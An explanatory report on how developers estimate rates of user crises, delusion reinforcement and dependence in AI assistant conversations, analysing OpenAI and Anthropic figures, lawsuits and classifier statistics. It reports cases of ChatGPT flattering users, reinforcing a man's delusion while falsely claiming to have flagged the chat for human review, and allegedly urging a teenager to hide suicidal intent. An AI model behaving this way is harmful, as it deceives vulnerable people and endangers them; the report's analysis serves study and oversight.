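# How often AI assistants meet users in crisis, reinforce delusions or undermine autonomy: estimates from real conversations

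## What is being counted, and why developers began to count it

Hundreds of millions of people write to AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and a small share of them write while planning suicide or losing touch with reality. Others rely on an assistant for decisions they used to make themselves. Since 2025 the companies that run these assistants have searched their own conversations to estimate how often this happens, and have published some of the results. The figures are mostly small fractions of very large totals. They are easy to misread, partly because a headline about chatbots and mental health may refer to what a user wrote, what the assistant replied, or what happened to the user afterward.

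A *crisis disclosure* is a message or conversation in which a user shows signs of acute danger, such as suicidal planning, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with fixed false beliefs) or mania (an abnormally driven, elated state, often with little sleep). Suppose a user asks for help with a cover letter, then adds that there is no point because they have chosen the day they will end their life. This counts as a crisis disclosure even if the assistant responds well, by stopping work on the letter, giving the number of a crisis line and asking whether someone can be with them.

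*Delusion reinforcement* occurs when an assistant confirms or elaborates a user's false belief instead of questioning it. Suppose a user believes that a motor built in their garage produces more energy than it consumes, and the assistant congratulates them on a breakthrough and drafts a letter to investors. Nobody is in acute danger and the user may have no illness, but the assistant's reply is still at fault. Delusion reinforcement is a serious form of *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate.

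The loss of independent judgment is harder to define. Suppose a user spends two months pasting in every message from their partner, asking what each one means and how to feel about it, and sending the assistant's suggested replies word for word. Each piece of advice may be sensible, but the user no longer judges the messages for themselves. Researchers at Anthropic later studied this idea, which they called "disempowerment".

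A single conversation can involve a crisis, a reinforced delusion and a surrendered decision. Suppose a user who has not slept for four nights writes that a higher power has chosen them to warn the world. The assistant agrees, and urges them to resign from their job and stop speaking to the sister who doubts them. The user replies that they will do whatever it advises. Separate counts of the three problems would each include this conversation, so adding them together would count it three times. The record also ends when the user closes the window, so the text alone cannot show whether they came to harm, for example by resigning or ending up in hospital, or whether they recovered.

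### From stored conversations to a percentage

Developers count from conversation logs, the company's records of what users and assistants wrote to each other. They first write a *taxonomy*, a guide to which conversations belong to a category and, often, which replies the developer wants from the assistant. Small choices of wording in the taxonomy affect which conversations are counted. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) classifies a user who seeks friendship or relief from loneliness under "companionship", but a user who wants help writing a comforting message for somebody else under "other".

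A *classifier*, in this field usually a language model given a conversation and a written question about it, then applies the taxonomy. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built several for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. One checks whether the assistant's latest message contains a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie", and returns yes, no or unsure. Every classifier makes mistakes, and two measures describe them. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category, and recall is the share of cases in the category that the classifier flags.

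Each estimate is a *prevalence*, the share of users, conversations or messages in a stated period that belong to a category. The choice of unit changes the number a great deal. If 1,000 people each hold ten conversations in a week and five of them each disclose a crisis once, the prevalence is 0.5% of users, 0.05% of conversations and a still smaller share of messages.

Having staff read the conversations would expose private matters that users confide and could distress the readers, and there are far too many conversations to read. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe Anthropic's alternative. A language model records a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and is instructed to leave out private details. Software groups conversations with similar attributes into clusters and discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts. A model writes a title and summary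 for each remaining cluster, and a final automated check removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see only the clusters and their sizes.

In a test on 19,476 synthetic transcripts whose topics the researchers knew in advance, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can separate topics such as coding and recipes, but much weaker evidence that it can identify psychosis, which users seldom state as a topic. Clio also discards small clusters to protect privacy, which makes very rare events harder to notice unless an analyst already thought to look for them.

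### Two studies of emotional use

Before developers published figures on crises, they used these tools to study a milder subject, *affective use*, which means conversations with an emotional or personal purpose.

In the OpenAI and MIT study, published in March 2025, Phang and colleagues wrote twenty-five classifiers and ran them over more than 3 million conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for speaking with ChatGPT aloud. No human read the conversations. The study compared randomly chosen voice users with heavy users, who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day of the study. Among the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most triggered most classifiers rarely or never, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*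 (2025) concluded that a platform-wide average can hide use this concentrated.

Alongside the log analysis, the MIT team ran a trial that randomly assigned participants to type or speak to ChatGPT and to discuss certain kinds of topics. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 completed the 28 days of daily use. The participants who used ChatGPT most reported more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this finding is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonelier people may use ChatGPT more.

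None of this measured crises, because the categories were broad: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. A user planning suicide could be counted under "vulnerability" along with one who was nervous about an exam. The sample also could not show how common these problems were across ChatGPT as a whole, since it consisted of voice users and deliberately over-represented the heaviest ones. In a separate preliminary comparison, Phang and colleagues had found that most of their classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations.

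Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* followed in June 2025 and did start from a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations, drawn from the free and Pro versions of Claude over about two weeks in April. The researchers first removed content creation, such as blog posts and short stories. A classifier then identified six kinds of affective conversation: counseling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay, and sexual roleplay. Roleplay counted only if the user had sent at least four messages. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample, which is the study's headline figure. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. To check the labels, three people classified 100 conversations that users had volunteered, for instance by submitting feedback. They agreed with Claude's label for the type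 of conversation 84.3% of the time.

The 2.9% figure cannot measure risk, though it has sometimes been used that way. Anthropic stated that the study did not examine the reinforcement of delusions or extreme patterns of use. The data certainly included suicidal users, since the researchers found that Claude often pushed back in counseling conversations when people expressed an intention to harm themselves. But the study did not count these users separately from others in the same category, which also covered workplace stress. Conversations involving delusions might not have been classified as affective at all. For example, a week of conversations with Claude about a world-changing theory of physics would probably count as discussions of physics under the study's definitions.

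Anthropic also reported that users' language tended to grow slightly more positive as conversations went on, and found the absence of clear downward spirals reassuring. That result has little bearing on crises either, because Anthropic instructed its sentiment classifier to rate tone and ignore subject matter. The prompt gives the example of a user who writes of feeling peace at the thought of death, which the model is to rate as positive. It would presumably also give very positive ratings to messages from a person in the elated phase of mania.

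### The events of 2025

A run of bad news, most of it about OpenAI, shifted developers' attention from users' emotions to emergencies. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, treats those emails as one of the first signs of trouble.

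On April 25 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users immediately complained about absurd flattery. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the fault to training. Developers train the model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kinds that score well. For this update OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

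According to the post-mortem, no test in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy. The model did well in offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared prompts, and in a trial release to a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good results and released it. Withdrawing the update did not fully solve the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that Altman had also described as too sycophantic, and this version remained the default for hundreds of millions of people.

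Reports of individual users soon followed. In June the New York Times described Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it in May about the idea that reality is a computer simulation. In the syndicated version, The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), Torres says that the chatbot distorted his sense of reality and almost killed him. A ChatGPT conversation of 300 hours and more than a million words persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a formula on which the fate of the world depended. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that ChatGPT repeatedly assured Brooks that it had flagged the exchange for human review, which it had no way to do.

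Steven Adler, the ex-researcher of that title, argued that OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect this behavior but had not connected them to the rest of its safety work. To support this, he ran classifiers from the OpenAI and MIT project on Brooks's transcript. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with the user, according to Futurism. That figure comes from one conversation, which Adler chose because it had gone wrong, and nobody can tell how unusual it is without the same measurement for ordinary conversations.

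By November 2025 Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists learn of cases from the families and users who contact them, so the true number could be far larger. Their reports also cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the crises or what share of users had them. Only OpenAI had the logs needed to estimate that share, but its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

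That gap became a legal matter on August 26, 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT made their son dependent on it, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and gave him instructions. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) recounts that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April. The system gave the last image he uploaded a score of zero. Of the flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%, so the number counted as alarming depends heavily on the threshold.

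If the allegation is right, OpenAI was detecting signs of self-harm in individual messages, but nobody was adding them up, either for each user or across all users. OpenAI's statement of the same day, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), is consistent with that. It describes classifiers that block individual replies and a human review team for users who threaten other people, but no comparable review for users who threaten only themselves. OpenAI conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimate severity. It also said that its new model, GPT-5, had cut undesirable replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, but it did not give GPT-4o's rate.

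OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its court response that November, it argued that he had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). No court has settled the question. A San Francisco court is now handling the case together with eleven others (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyzes the separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026.

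By the time of that court response, OpenAI had begun to search conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm. It had also published its first percentages in October 2025, including an estimate that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

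## OpenAI's estimates of psychosis, suicidal planning and emotional attachment

The 0.07% estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an October 27 post mainly about an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on October 3 and says it cut undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. OpenAI also estimated in the post how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It gave each estimate as a share of users active in a given week and as a share of messages.

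| Problem | Share of weekly users | What OpenAI counts among users | Share of messages | What OpenAI counts among messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania" | 0.01% | Same wording |
| Suicide | 0.15% | "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" | 0.05% | "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent" |
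| Emotional attachment | 0.15% | "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" | 0.03% | Same wording |

All six figures describe what users wrote, not how often ChatGPT reinforced a delusion or what happened to users afterward. The estimates for psychosis, mania and suicide concern crisis disclosures. Emotional attachment to a chatbot is not an emergency, but it is the only one of these problems that requires a chatbot.

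### What each category covers

OpenAI's mental health taxonomy covers serious conditions such as psychosis and mania, and weaker signals such as isolated delusions, meaning false beliefs without the other symptoms. The published wording mentions only "emergencies", so the 0.07% figure probably excludes the weaker signals, although OpenAI does not state this. Including them could raise the figure substantially. A classifier might well have labeled Allan Brooks's long conversation about his formula as an isolated delusion, or as an ordinary conversation about mathematics.

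In one example from the post that is much easier to classify, a user writes after a long exchange that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, and begs for help in making it stop. Mania can be harder to recognize in text. The Australian article *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* quotes a health service that lists grandiose ideas and increased energy among the symptoms of mania, but a company founder may show both in the week before a product launch without being manic.

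OpenAI says it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common among mental health emergencies and their symptoms tend to be intense and serious. Depression is common too, but OpenAI considered that its existing work on suicide and self-harm already dealt with the most acute cases. The clinicians it consulted endorsed these priorities. Because of them, the published figures probably omit severely depressed users who never mention suicide, as well as users with eating disorders.

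OpenAI's suicide figures for users and for messages are easy to misread because they use different definitions. The user figure includes only people who give explicit indicators of planning or intent. The message figure also includes implicit indicators and *ideation*, the clinical term for thinking about suicide, with or without a plan. Someone who writes that their family would be better off without them might be counted only in the message figure. OpenAI did not publish the share of users who express any suicidal thoughts, which is presumably higher than the 0.15% who meet the user definition. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* conflates the two definitions by reporting that the 0.15% of users account for the 0.05% of messages. Neither figure explicitly covers self-harm without suicidal intent, although OpenAI placed both under the heading of self-harm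 and suicide.

For emotional attachment, OpenAI's taxonomy separates healthy use from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The published figure counts "potentially heightened" attachment, which seems to be a lower threshold. In OpenAI's example of a conversation indicating emotional reliance, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. That remark might reflect months of withdrawal from friends or one bad evening. Evidence that would distinguish the two, such as missed work or neglected friends, usually appears in the conversation only if the user mentions it. This category probably has the vaguest boundary of the three, and a small change in the taxonomy could change the estimate substantially.

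### From percentages to people

OpenAI published only percentages. Journalists converted them into numbers of people by multiplying them by the company's count of weekly users, then more than 800 million. Gizmodo also estimated numbers of messages, using OpenAI's total of about 18 billion a week. The table below repeats these calculations and adds the range each result could fall in if OpenAI rounded every percentage to the nearest 0.01%.

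| Problem | People per week | Range from rounding | Messages per week | Range from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 560,000 | 520,000 to 600,000 | 1.8 million | 0.9 to 2.7 million |
| Suicide | 1.2 million | 1.16 to 1.24 million | 9 million | 8.1 to 9.9 million |
| Emotional attachment | 1.2 million | 1.16 to 1.24 million | 5.4 million | 4.5 to 6.3 million |

Rounding matters most for the smallest figure. A published 0.01% can stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the actual share of messages that suggest psychosis or mania could be up to 50% lower or higher. For the 0.07% of users, the same rounding changes the figure by at most about 7% either way. Rounding could also hide changes over time. The share of messages could more than double, from 0.006% to 0.014%, and OpenAI could correctly publish 0.01% both times.

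Dividing messages by people gives a rough idea of how much each flagged user writes about the problem. For psychosis or mania, 1.8 million messages from 560,000 people is about 3.2 messages each per week, while the average ChatGPT user sends 22 or 23 messages on all topics. Because of rounding, the true average for flagged users could be anywhere between 1.5 and 5.2. The calculation also uses totals of 800 million users and 18 billion messages, which are not in OpenAI's post and may come from different months. A modest mismatch between them would raise the average from about three messages to four.

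An average of three or four flagged messages per user seems low for people in a sustained episode of psychosis who turn to a chatbot about it. Many of the flagged users may have sent a single ambiguous line, while a few sent hundreds of messages. Emotional use of ChatGPT was similarly concentrated among a few users in the study by OpenAI and MIT. The classifier may also miss many messages that look ordinary on their own, such as a question about flight paths from the user who fears aircraft. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by publishing how many users sent one flagged message, how many sent ten, and so on.

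The same division gives 4.5 messages per person for emotional attachment and 7.5 for suicide. The suicide figure is too high for the 1.2 million users whom OpenAI flagged for planning or intent, because the 9 million messages also include vaguer expressions of suicidal thoughts, some of which must come from other users.

Gizmodo also added the three groups together to get nearly three million people. The sum is 0.37% of 800 million, or 2.96 million, but it counts some people more than once. OpenAI states in a footnote that some users show signs of more than one problem, such as self-harm and emotional reliance. The size of the overlap is unknown, so the true total is somewhere between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlapped as much as possible, and 2.96 million, if they didn't overlap at all.

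OpenAI's figures cover the users active in one week, and many of them may return the next week in the same condition. The total showing signs of psychosis or mania over a year could therefore range from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. Both extremes are unrealistic, since some episodes last for months and others pass within days, but the weekly figure alone is not enough to narrow the range.

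### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI did not state how many users or messages it examined, how often its classifiers make mistakes, or how wide the margins of error are. It gave no breakdown by age or country. It did not identify the week or weeks it studied, or explain how many flagged messages it takes for a user to be counted.

The missing sample size matters most if the sample was small. In a random sample of 10,000 users, a rate of 0.07% would mean seven people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.14%. In a sample of one million, it would mean 700 people, and the range would be about 0.065% to 0.075%, roughly the same as the uncertainty from rounding. OpenAI has enough traffic to draw a very large sample, so sampling error is probably not the main problem.

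The missing error rates are more serious, because a larger sample would not correct a classifier that makes the same mistake every time. OpenAI says in a footnote that detecting enough of these cases means tolerating some false positives, which would raise the estimates. In August, it had admitted that its content-blocking classifiers tended to underestimate severity. If the classifiers behind the October figures also tend to do this, that would lower the estimates. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

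More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, but OpenAI does not report that any of them checked the counts. It says they wrote ideal replies, analyzed and rated replies from different models, and gave general guidance. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's reply was desirable. It published no figure for how often they would agree that a given user was showing signs of mania.

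A breakdown by age or country could change how alarming the figures look. For example, if 0.3% of users in one tenth of the user base showed signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.044% of everyone else did, the overall rate would still round to 0.07%, but the rate in the smaller group would be nearly seven times that in the rest. Psychiatrists would want to know whether young adults are such a group, since psychotic disorders often begin at that age. Differences between countries would be harder to interpret, because a classifier may detect distress better in some languages than in others.

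OpenAI published a companion document the same day, an addendum to the model's system card, which is a developer's report on its safety tests. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with the October 3 version in offline evaluations. On prepared conversations with signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The addendum does not include OpenAI's prevalence estimates, or their sample sizes, classifier error rates or breakdowns of users.

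Three scores that the addendum gives as 92.6%, 97.6% and 50.7% appear in OpenAI's post as 92%, 97% and 50%, so the company seems to have rounded them down. If it also rounded down its prevalence figures, the share of messages suggesting psychosis or mania, reported as 0.01%, could be anywhere from 0.01% to just under 0.02%. That would be between 1.8 and 3.6 million messages a week, and the usual figure of 1.8 million would be the lowest possible value.

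OpenAI called these numbers an initial analysis and its best current estimates, and warned that they "may change materially" as it refines its taxonomies and methods and as users' behavior changes. It added that even small differences in measurement can significantly affect numbers this low, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. A lower figure for psychosis and mania in a later report could therefore reflect a change in the taxonomy or classifier rather than fewer users in crisis.

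### Later figures from OpenAI

OpenAI does not appear to have published new rates for any of the three problems since the October 2025 post, but its audience has grown by half. The company reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* gave the same number for ChatGPT in October. At the old rates, 1.2 billion users would include 840,000 each week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.8 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.8 million with heightened attachment.

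Those numbers are only an illustration, because they assume that the rates have stayed the same even though the users and the product have changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks than before, and that the user base has become more global and diverse. More frequent use alone could raise the weekly share of users whom a classifier flags, since it gives each person more occasions to mention a crisis. New users who come mainly for help with homework or spreadsheets could lower it. The data come from OpenAI Signals, a regular statistical series on the use of ChatGPT's individual plans, in which the company could also report crisis disclosures.

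In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections that switches on automatically when users say they are between 13 and 17 or when OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company has added evaluations for under-18s to its system cards, covering subjects including self-harm and eating disorders. These are offline evaluations on difficult cases, so they measure how well a model replies, not how often teenagers raise these subjects. However, with the launch OpenAI now sorts accounts by age, so it should be able to calculate separate crisis rates for teenagers and adults. It has also promised to "measure and publish" what it learns.

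OpenAI published its first report on teen use on October 7, 2026. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Reuters, in Geo News, 2026), teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. OpenAI also found that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

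None of these figures measures how often teenagers are in crisis, and time spent is a poor substitute because a teenager can disclose a suicide plan in two minutes or spend three hours revising for a chemistry exam. The average could be low even if a few teenagers use ChatGPT very heavily. A small percentage can also be many people, since 2% of every 10 million teenage users would be 200,000. The result for break reminders is hard to interpret without a comparison, because some of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a random selection of long conversations and comparing how soon conversations ended with and without it.

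On the same day, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, released its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The assessment rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, after tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, the linked parent accounts received no alerts.

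In these tests, the testers knew which accounts contained a crisis disclosure, so they could check whether OpenAI's system reacted. The tests cannot show how many real teenagers disclose a crisis, because the testers wrote the messages. A missed alert is only weak evidence that OpenAI would also miss the conversation when counting for its estimates, since it may reserve alerts for the most severe cases. OpenAI also disputes the result. According to Geo News, a spokesperson said that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that the testers may have finished before the parental controls were working. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with several weeks of past conversations on sensitive topics.

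## How classifier flags become an estimate of a rare event

A figure like OpenAI's 0.07% starts with a classifier that scans a very large number of conversations and flags a few. It flags some conversations wrongly and misses others it should have flagged. When the category is rare, wrong flags can outnumber right ones even if the classifier seldom errs. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote to its October 2025 post, comparing it to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

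The footnote gives no error rates for this imaginary test. Suppose it detects 99% of sick people and correctly clears 99.9% of healthy ones. In a population of one million, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Healthy | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,099 | 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of ill people whom the test flags, 99 out of 100 in the top row. *Specificity* is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag, 998,900 out of 999,900, and one minus the specificity is the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged people who are ill, which in the first column is 99 out of 1,099, or 9%. Using the flagged share as the prevalence would give 0.11%, eleven times the true 0.01%.

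A classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common the condition is, so it changes when the classifier moves from a test to real traffic. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a crisis filter from the health technology company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. The filter flagged 898 messages and was right about 891, a precision of 99%. The researchers calculated that precision would fall to 72% if 2% of messages were crises. If 0.07% were crises, it would be about 8%.

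*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI test with a similar limitation, which compared AI judges that look for faulty replies. The test set mixed real traffic with conversations by human testers, and problems were deliberately made more common than in ordinary use. Newer models were better judges, but their precision on this set would not carry over to production traffic.

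### Correcting the flagged share

The arithmetic of the disease example works for any classifier. Call the true prevalence π, the recall Se (short for sensitivity, its other name) and the specificity Sp. People who belong to the category make up a share π of the population, and the classifier flags a fraction Se of them. Everyone else makes up a share 1 − π, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of them. The total flagged share, p, is therefore:

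p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

A developer observes p and wants to know π. Multiplying out the brackets gives p = (Se + Sp − 1)π + (1 − Sp), which rearranges to:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The numerator subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share. Dividing by the denominator scales up the result to account for missed cases.

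Suppose that exactly 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and that the classifier has a recall of 90%. The result then depends almost entirely on specificity:

| Specificity | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.06% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 0.163% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.073% | 86% |
| 99.999% | 0.064% | 98% |

Raising specificity from 99.9% to 99.99% more than halves the flagged share. Lowering recall from 90% to 80% has a much smaller effect. At a specificity of 99.99%, it reduces the flagged share from 0.073% to 0.066%.

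*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains why false positives can distort an estimate of a rare event more than missed cases do. A model can miss only the few cases that exist, but its false positives come from the whole of the rest of the population and can outnumber the true cases many times over. Pinterest, which estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules, therefore tunes its labeling model mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping recall above a set level.

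In the 99.99% row, the flagged share is almost exactly right, partly by luck. The classifier misses 0.007% of all users and wrongly flags 0.010%, so the two errors nearly cancel out. One in seven flagged users is still flagged wrongly.

OpenAI has not said whether its 0.07% is a raw flagged share or a corrected estimate. If it is raw, the false-positive rate per user cannot be much above 0.07%, or false flags alone would exceed the published total. With 90% recall and 99.99% specificity, the true prevalence would be 0.067%. With the same recall and 99.95% specificity, it would be only 0.022%, and about 70% of the flagged users would be false positives. With 50% recall and 99.99% specificity, it would be 0.12%. Among 800 million users, these estimates range from about 180,000 to 960,000 people.

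False positives also distort trends. If the true rate halved from 0.07% to 0.035%, the share flagged by a classifier with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity would fall by only about a fifth, from 0.163% to 0.131%. If the true rate stayed at 0.07% but specificity fell from 99.99% to 99.98%, the flagged share would rise by 14%. Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises as suspect for this reason. Pinterest relabels the same items, and experts check those that most affect the total before anyone accepts the rise as real.

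### From messages to users

A classifier that reads one message at a time has many chances to make a mistake about each user. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, report that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one in 20,000 harmless messages (0.005%). If its errors are independent, about 0.13% of users who send 26 harmless messages would have at least one false flag that week (1 − 0.99995^26).

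That is nearly twice the share of users OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania, but the same errors would account for only half of the 0.01% of messages it reported. An error rate that looks tolerable for estimating the share of messages can therefore be too high for estimating the share of users.

Since OpenAI published a lower number, its false-positive rate must be lower than this, its method must count users differently, or the errors must cluster among certain users. Some clustering is likely, because a novelist working on a book about demonic possession might trigger false flags every day, while most users never trigger one. With clustering, fewer people receive the same number of false flags, so this error rate could falsely flag at most 0.13% of users.

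OpenAI could also require two flagged messages before it counts a user. If errors were independent, about one user in 1.2 million would be a false positive. But the rule would exclude everyone who mentioned a crisis just once, and OpenAI's figures imply that the average flagged user sends only about four such messages.

Recall also improves when a user sends several crisis messages. A classifier that catches 60% of crisis messages would flag 94% of users who send three, if its misses are independent. Both effects raise the chance of flagging people who write a lot. At a false-positive rate of 0.005%, someone who sends 500 harmless messages in a week has a 2.5% chance of a false flag, compared with 0.025% for someone who sends five.

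Correcting the share of users flagged therefore requires error rates measured at the level of users. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, measured recall by type of fault but the flagged share by conversation turn. Because of this mismatch, it offers its corrected figures only as order-of-magnitude illustrations. In one batch the automated check flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a prevalence from zero flags.

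### How developers can measure the errors

The basic way to measure a classifier's error rates is to have people label a sample of conversations and compare their labels with the classifier's. To protect privacy, Chatterji and colleagues never looked at users' messages, so they checked their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. The error rates on WildChat may not hold for people who confide in ChatGPT privately.

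In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between consenting users and Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. A language model searched 20,000 conversations for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then read 600 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the model's labels, and found either in six. The model had flagged all six, plus five others.

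This gives a recall of 100%, a specificity of 99.2% and a precision of 55%. With only six true cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 54% to 100%. The model is useful for Ash, where 1% of the sampled conversations belonged to the category. But with the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.07%, it would flag 0.91% of conversations, and only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

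Establishing a specificity of 99.99% takes far more reading. If people check n conversations outside the category and the classifier flagged none of them, the false-positive rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a false-positive rate of 3/n would leave only about a 5% chance of seeing no errors in n conversations.

To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 conversations without the event, all correctly left unflagged by the classifier. Reading them at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. Anthropic checked its labels for emotional use on 100 volunteered conversations. By the same rule, that check could not have established a false-positive rate below 3%, even if every label had been right.

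A random sample is also an inefficient way to measure recall, since 30,000 randomly chosen users would include only about 21 true cases at a prevalence of 0.07%. Many classifiers also produce a score, which developers can use to decide which conversations people should read. Suppose staff read one in ten high-scoring conversations and one in 10,000 of the rest, chosen at random. If each high-scoring conversation they read counts as ten and each of the others as 10,000, the estimate remains unbiased. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) explains that a simple random sample is also unbiased, but that oversampling by score gives a narrower interval for the same number of labels.

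At Pinterest, this kind of sampling increased the share of violations among the labeled items by a factor of 6 to 11. But weighting too aggressively can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the most aggressive weighting produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did, because a few low-scoring items each represented so many others that they dominated the result.

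Staff also need to read some low-scoring conversations, because reading only flagged ones reveals nothing about missed cases. Suppose a classifier flags 700 of one million conversations, and staff read 1,000 of the others. If they found one missed case, it would represent about 1,000 in the full set, more than the 700 flagged. If they found none, there could still be almost 3,000 missed cases by the rule of three. It makes sense to concentrate the reading just below the flagging threshold, where missed cases are probably most common.

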